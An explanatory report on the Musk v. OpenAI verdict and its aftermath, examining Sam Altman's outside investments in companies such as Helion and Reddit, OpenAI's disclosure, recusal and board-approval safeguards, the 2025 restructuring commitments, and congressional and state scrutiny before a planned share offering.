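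Broadly, a claim was too late if Musk knew, or should have known, the basis for it before the relevant cut-off date. The small technology site devtake gives the dates as August 5, 2021, August 5, 2022 and November 14, 2021. These fit the history of the case, since the first two are three years and two years before Musk filed the federal suit, and the last is three years before the amended complaint, which added Microsoft.

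The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form. They did not find that a challenge to the Reddit or Helion deals would have been late. Both deals date from 2024, well after all three cut-offs.

No ruling in the case decided whether any of the deals was unfair to OpenAI.

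Musk wrote that the judge and jury had ruled only on "a calendar technicality". He was right that they had not reached the merits, so the verdict does not support his claim that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves "by stealing a charity".

### The appeal and the remaining claims

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and The Next Web (2026) reported in mid-June that his lawyers still planned to. No decision on an appeal had been reported by December 2026, and it is unclear whether he has filed one. The unfinished claims could delay an appeal, because a party can normally appeal only after the trial court has disposed of the whole case, unless the judge enters a separate final judgment on part of it.

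Those claims include the antitrust allegations against OpenAI and Microsoft, which Gonzalez Rogers put on hold so that the core claims could go to trial sooner. In *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, Swift (2026) did not expect the trial testimony about fierce competition in AI to make the antitrust allegations easier to prove. OpenAI's counterclaims over Musk's takeover bid, which the judge allowed to proceed in August 2025, also appear unresolved.

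An appeal against the verdict alone would not revive the self-dealing count. Musk or Zilis would also have to persuade the Ninth Circuit that the March 2025 ruling on former members was wrong, but Musk's public complaints have been about the timing finding. Even if they won on standing, the dates in the complaint would still exclude the Reddit and Helion deals.

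## Disclosure, recusal and independent approval at OpenAI

Altman generally answers the allegations by saying that he fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself where appropriate, The Mendocino Voice reported from the trial. When a chief executive has large outside investments, the usual safeguards are disclosure, recusal, and approval by people who have no stake in the deal and do not depend on the executive. OpenAI has a conflict-of-interest policy but has not published its details, so outsiders have to judge the safeguards from testimony and press reports.

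### What Altman told the board

Disclosure requires an executive to tell the board what they own, and how a proposed deal would affect it, before the board decides. Altman has a lot to disclose. Quartz, citing a 2024 Wall Street Journal investigation, valued his holdings in hundreds of start-ups at $2.8 billion or more. He has also pledged start-up shares as collateral for a JPMorgan credit line to fund more investments, according to Business Today (2026). A list of his interests could go out of date within months.

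When the board fired Altman in November 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid". Altman testified that the directors would not explain this even to him, as Lopatto and Field reported in The Verge's live coverage of the trial.

The most direct evidence about Altman's outside investments comes from the Wall Street Journal, which the House Oversight Committee (2026) quoted in a letter to him. The Journal reported that OpenAI's directors had worried about how little they knew of his investments, and that the gaps made it "impossible to understand" how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals. The complaint is serious, but it is a newspaper's account of what directors thought, and nobody has published the disclosures he did make.

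The sworn testimony is mostly about Altman's honesty and management rather than OpenAI's deals with companies he backed. Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, said she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. She attributed the firing to a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour rather than any one action, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field. Tasha McCauley, another of those directors, described resistance to oversight, lies and complaints from senior staff, Piedmont Exedra reports. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was also on the board, confirmed writing a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other, according to Fortune (2026).

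Musk's lawyers also alleged that Altman released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and falsely told colleagues that it didn't need one. They asked David Schizer, their paid expert on nonprofit governance, to assume this was true, and he said a board could not accept such conduct.

All of this is relevant to whether directors could rely on what Altman told them, but it doesn't show that he hid a stake in Reddit or Stripe.

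A short Verge post from the trial, *We are going through the removal of Sam Altman from OpenAI*, attributes the firing primarily to Altman's lack of candour about his interests in the OpenAI Startup Fund. The post does not name the witness, and its account is hard to reconcile with Toner's testimony that no single action was responsible. Altman testified that he never received money from the fund. He said he ran it as general partner because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity, and anyone with equity would have faced adverse tax consequences. This explanation does not cover what he told the board about the position, or when.

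Shivon Zilis gave the clearest testimony about one of the disputed deals. She said the idea of a contract with Helion, in which Altman and Brockman had both invested, "felt super out of left field" because the company had no product yet. Her main objection was that fusion was a speculative bet. If she knew about the two men's stakes at the time, disclosure worked here. But she is not a neutral witness, because Musk is the father of her children and his lawyers represented her. Robertson and colleagues also noted that her answers often differed slightly from her deposition.

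Altman blamed "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" and said he was "not trying to deceive the board", SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated the firing for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the directors were entitled to fire Altman but that nothing he had done obliged them to, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI released only a summary, and neither finding establishes that his disclosures were complete. Zilis testified that her greatest concern was that the firm, in her view, had not told the public what really happened.

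### Who negotiates when Altman steps aside

When Molo asked Altman what his recusal from the Helion dealings had meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", GeekWire reports. That is narrower than a strict recusal, which would keep an interested executive out of a deal from the first suggestion to the final vote. Under the recusal Altman described, an executive could still propose a supplier and perhaps talk to the negotiators.

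He may have made such a proposal again recently. The House Oversight Committee's letter cites an April 2026 Wall Street Journal report that Altman proposed OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. OpenAI would have received about 1.4 percent of the company, while Altman's stake of about a third would have been worth more than $10 billion on paper. No one has publicly confirmed that OpenAI invested, and Helion's June 2026 funding round valued it at less than half of the proposed $35 billion. Even if the report is right, Altman could still have kept to his own definition of recusal.

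Even if Altman withdrew completely, whoever negotiated in his place would probably still report to him, directly or indirectly. They would know which company he had backed, and he would have influence over their careers. The same report said that some employees avoided a Slack channel about the Helion investment for fear their comments might end up in court. They were worried about a lawsuit rather than Altman's reaction, but the effect is similar, because a board needs frank advice from its staff and some of them did not want to put it in writing.

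Brockman, OpenAI's president, is not an obvious substitute either, because he could gain from some of the same deals. He disclosed at the trial that he holds stakes in two start-ups backed by Altman and a percentage of Altman's family fund.

Altman replies that the boards of the companies involved make the decision, and OpenAI's directors do not report to him. There is also a practical case for letting him take some part. He said OpenAI's board asked him to join the Reddit talks because he had the most context; the talks grew out of mediation under threat of legal action. He also testified that he spends "a huge percentage" of his time securing energy and computing power for OpenAI, so excluding him from dealings with every supplier he has invested in would remove him from an important part of his job.

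That is a fair point about cost, but it also shows how large the overlap was, since Altman did this work while chairing a company that hoped to sell energy to OpenAI. One solution would be for the negotiators on such deals to report to independent directors instead of to him. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI does this. Altman said he knew of a second agreement with Helion, from March 2026, but was not familiar with its details, as one would expect if he had stayed out of it.

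### Who approves the deals

Approval means little unless the directors who give it are independent of the executive's interests, well informed and willing to refuse. When the WilmerHale review ended in March 2024, OpenAI announced new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, a whistleblower hotline and more board committees. According to the Wall Street Journal report that the House Oversight Committee cites, the new board also created an audit committee to review potential conflicts involving directors and officers, including Altman. OpenAI has not said publicly which deals this committee has reviewed or whether it has ever rejected one.

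Musk's lawyers argued that Altman's allies dominated the board. But the board fired Altman in November 2023, which it is unlikely to have done if he controlled it. The aftermath gives the argument more support. Altman returned within days and Toner and McCauley left the board, so any later director knows that two of the people who opposed him lost their seats.

But two accounts suggest that the directors lost their seats because they had handled the firing badly, not because they had questioned Altman. Mira Murati, a former OpenAI executive who was critical of Altman in her own testimony, said that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and that she had wanted him back. Sutskever said he had supported Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Rejecting a contract is also a much smaller step than firing a chief executive.

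The board that took over said it unanimously backed Altman's leadership. Tong and Tiwary (2024) report that Altman rejoined the board alongside new members including Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's directors can say no. Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's safety committee, testified that it had twice formally requested delays to models and had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, called this encouraging. But those requests concerned the release of AI models, and there is no public example of the board rejecting a contract with one of Altman's companies.

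### The restructuring agreements of October 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its main business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit kept a stake of about 26 percent, worth $130 billion, and the power to appoint the company's directors, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for commitments.

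The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains most of those that bear on conflicts of interest:

- A majority of the company's directors must be independent.
- Only independent directors may sit on its audit and risk, compensation, and nominating and governance committees.
- OpenAI must have "robust" conflict-of-interest policies.
- Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each.

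These rules can cover contracts that section 5233 may not, because the new committees belong to the company that now runs the business, not to the charity. But the memorandum does not mention Altman's investments or define what counts as a robust policy, and the company's own board decides which directors are independent. The memorandum also preserves both sides' rights over other transactions, so Bonta did not approve any of the earlier deals by signing it.

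Delaware's main demand is that directors consider only OpenAI's mission, and not investors' profits, when they decide on safety and security (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). This would rarely affect a supply contract, because buying electricity or licensing data would not normally be a safety or security decision. Delaware's published list of commitments does not mention directors' outside investments.

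Both states also required OpenAI to name, within a year, a second director who, like Kolter, would serve only on the nonprofit's board. Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had not yet done so. It had instead added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that is an OpenAI customer, which is a reason to ask how the board judges independence, though it does not make them allies of Altman. The deadline was in late October, and it is unclear whether OpenAI met it.

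### Does owning no OpenAI shares make Altman disinterested?

*The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI's Sam Altman Rich* (Jin, Dotan and Hagey, 2024) reports that Altman has said he owns no stake in OpenAI because he does not want the lure of wealth to corrupt the safe development of AI. His salary was about $65,000 a year. If he holds no shares, he has less to gain from raising OpenAI's profits at the expense of its mission, which is an advantage in someone who runs a business controlled by a charity.

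The argument fails when OpenAI is the buyer. If OpenAI overpaid Helion by $100 million, Altman's share of the overpayment would be roughly $33 million, because he owns about a third of Helion. He would bear none of the loss as a shareholder, because he owns no OpenAI shares. In May 2026, a group of state attorneys general wrote more generally that his finances had "only limited alignment with OpenAI's financial performance", according to Infinity Compliance's *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*.

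Giving Altman shares in OpenAI would not solve the problem. If he owned 5 percent of the company, the same overpayment would cost him about $5 million, still leaving him with a net gain of $28 million. The incentive to overpay disappears only if his share of OpenAI is at least as large as his share of the supplier. That might be realistic for a company like Reddit, where he owned 7.6 percent, but not for Helion. Boards of public companies typically also bar top executives from taking significant stakes in outside ventures.

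Altman's conflict of interest depends on what he owns when OpenAI makes a decision, and an old stake gains as much from a contract as a new one. In his defense, many of his investments are older than the deals. He was among Reddit's first investors and invested early in Stripe, so he did not buy those stakes because he knew an OpenAI contract was coming. This defense is weaker for Helion, because Altman joined a funding round announced in January 2025, after Helion had signed its first agreement with OpenAI.

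The better defence is that OpenAI chose these suppliers on merit. If it would have picked the same companies at the same prices under a chief executive with no stake in them, it lost nothing. Rival bids and the board's papers could show this, but they are not public.

### Musk's rivalry with OpenAI

Musk owned a competitor and had tried to buy OpenAI's assets, so he had strong reasons to attack the company whether or not the deals were fair. Altman testified that there were many efforts to recruit OpenAI's staff after Musk announced xAI. In emails shown at the trial, Zilis promoted Musk's earlier plan to fold OpenAI into Tesla.

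This is a good reason to check Musk's claims against documents, and to be wary when his lawyers assert something only "on information and belief". But it doesn't affect whether OpenAI paid a fair price for Reddit's data, or whether its directors knew what Altman owned when they voted. The 2023 board's reported worries also came before Musk's first lawsuit.

### Congress, the states and the share offering

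James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman on May 8, 2026, during the trial. He said the committee was investigating whether people use charitable money to inflate the value of companies in which an executive or director has an interest. He asked for a briefing on OpenAI's audit committee and for every conflict-of-interest policy OpenAI had had since 2015, all by May 22. The letter was not a subpoena, and neither OpenAI's response nor any findings are public. It puts pressure on OpenAI but adds no new facts about the deals, because Comer's evidence about Altman came from press reports, including coverage of the trial.

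Four days later, ten Republican state attorneys general, led by Montana's Austin Knudsen, asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to give OpenAI's filings especially strict scrutiny. The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* quotes their claim, which no court has found to be true, that Altman has "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest". They were concerned that state pension funds could end up owning OpenAI shares without choosing to, because major share indexes are likely to add the company soon after it lists.

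OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for a share offering (Fortune, *We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it*, 2026). Chang expected the filing to bring closer scrutiny of Altman's investments and of related-party transactions, which are deals with insiders, major investors and others with close ties to the company (*OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, 2026).

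Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026) repeats a report by The Information, based on leaked figures, that 45 percent of OpenAI's spending in the first quarter went to related parties. Its example of a related party is Microsoft, an investor that also supplies computing power, so the figure does not measure how much went to companies Altman has backed.

A public version of the filing would normally have to describe significant deals in which a director or executive has a material interest. As of December 2026, OpenAI is not known to have published one. Not For Private Gain reported in September that the offering was planned for 2027 or sooner.
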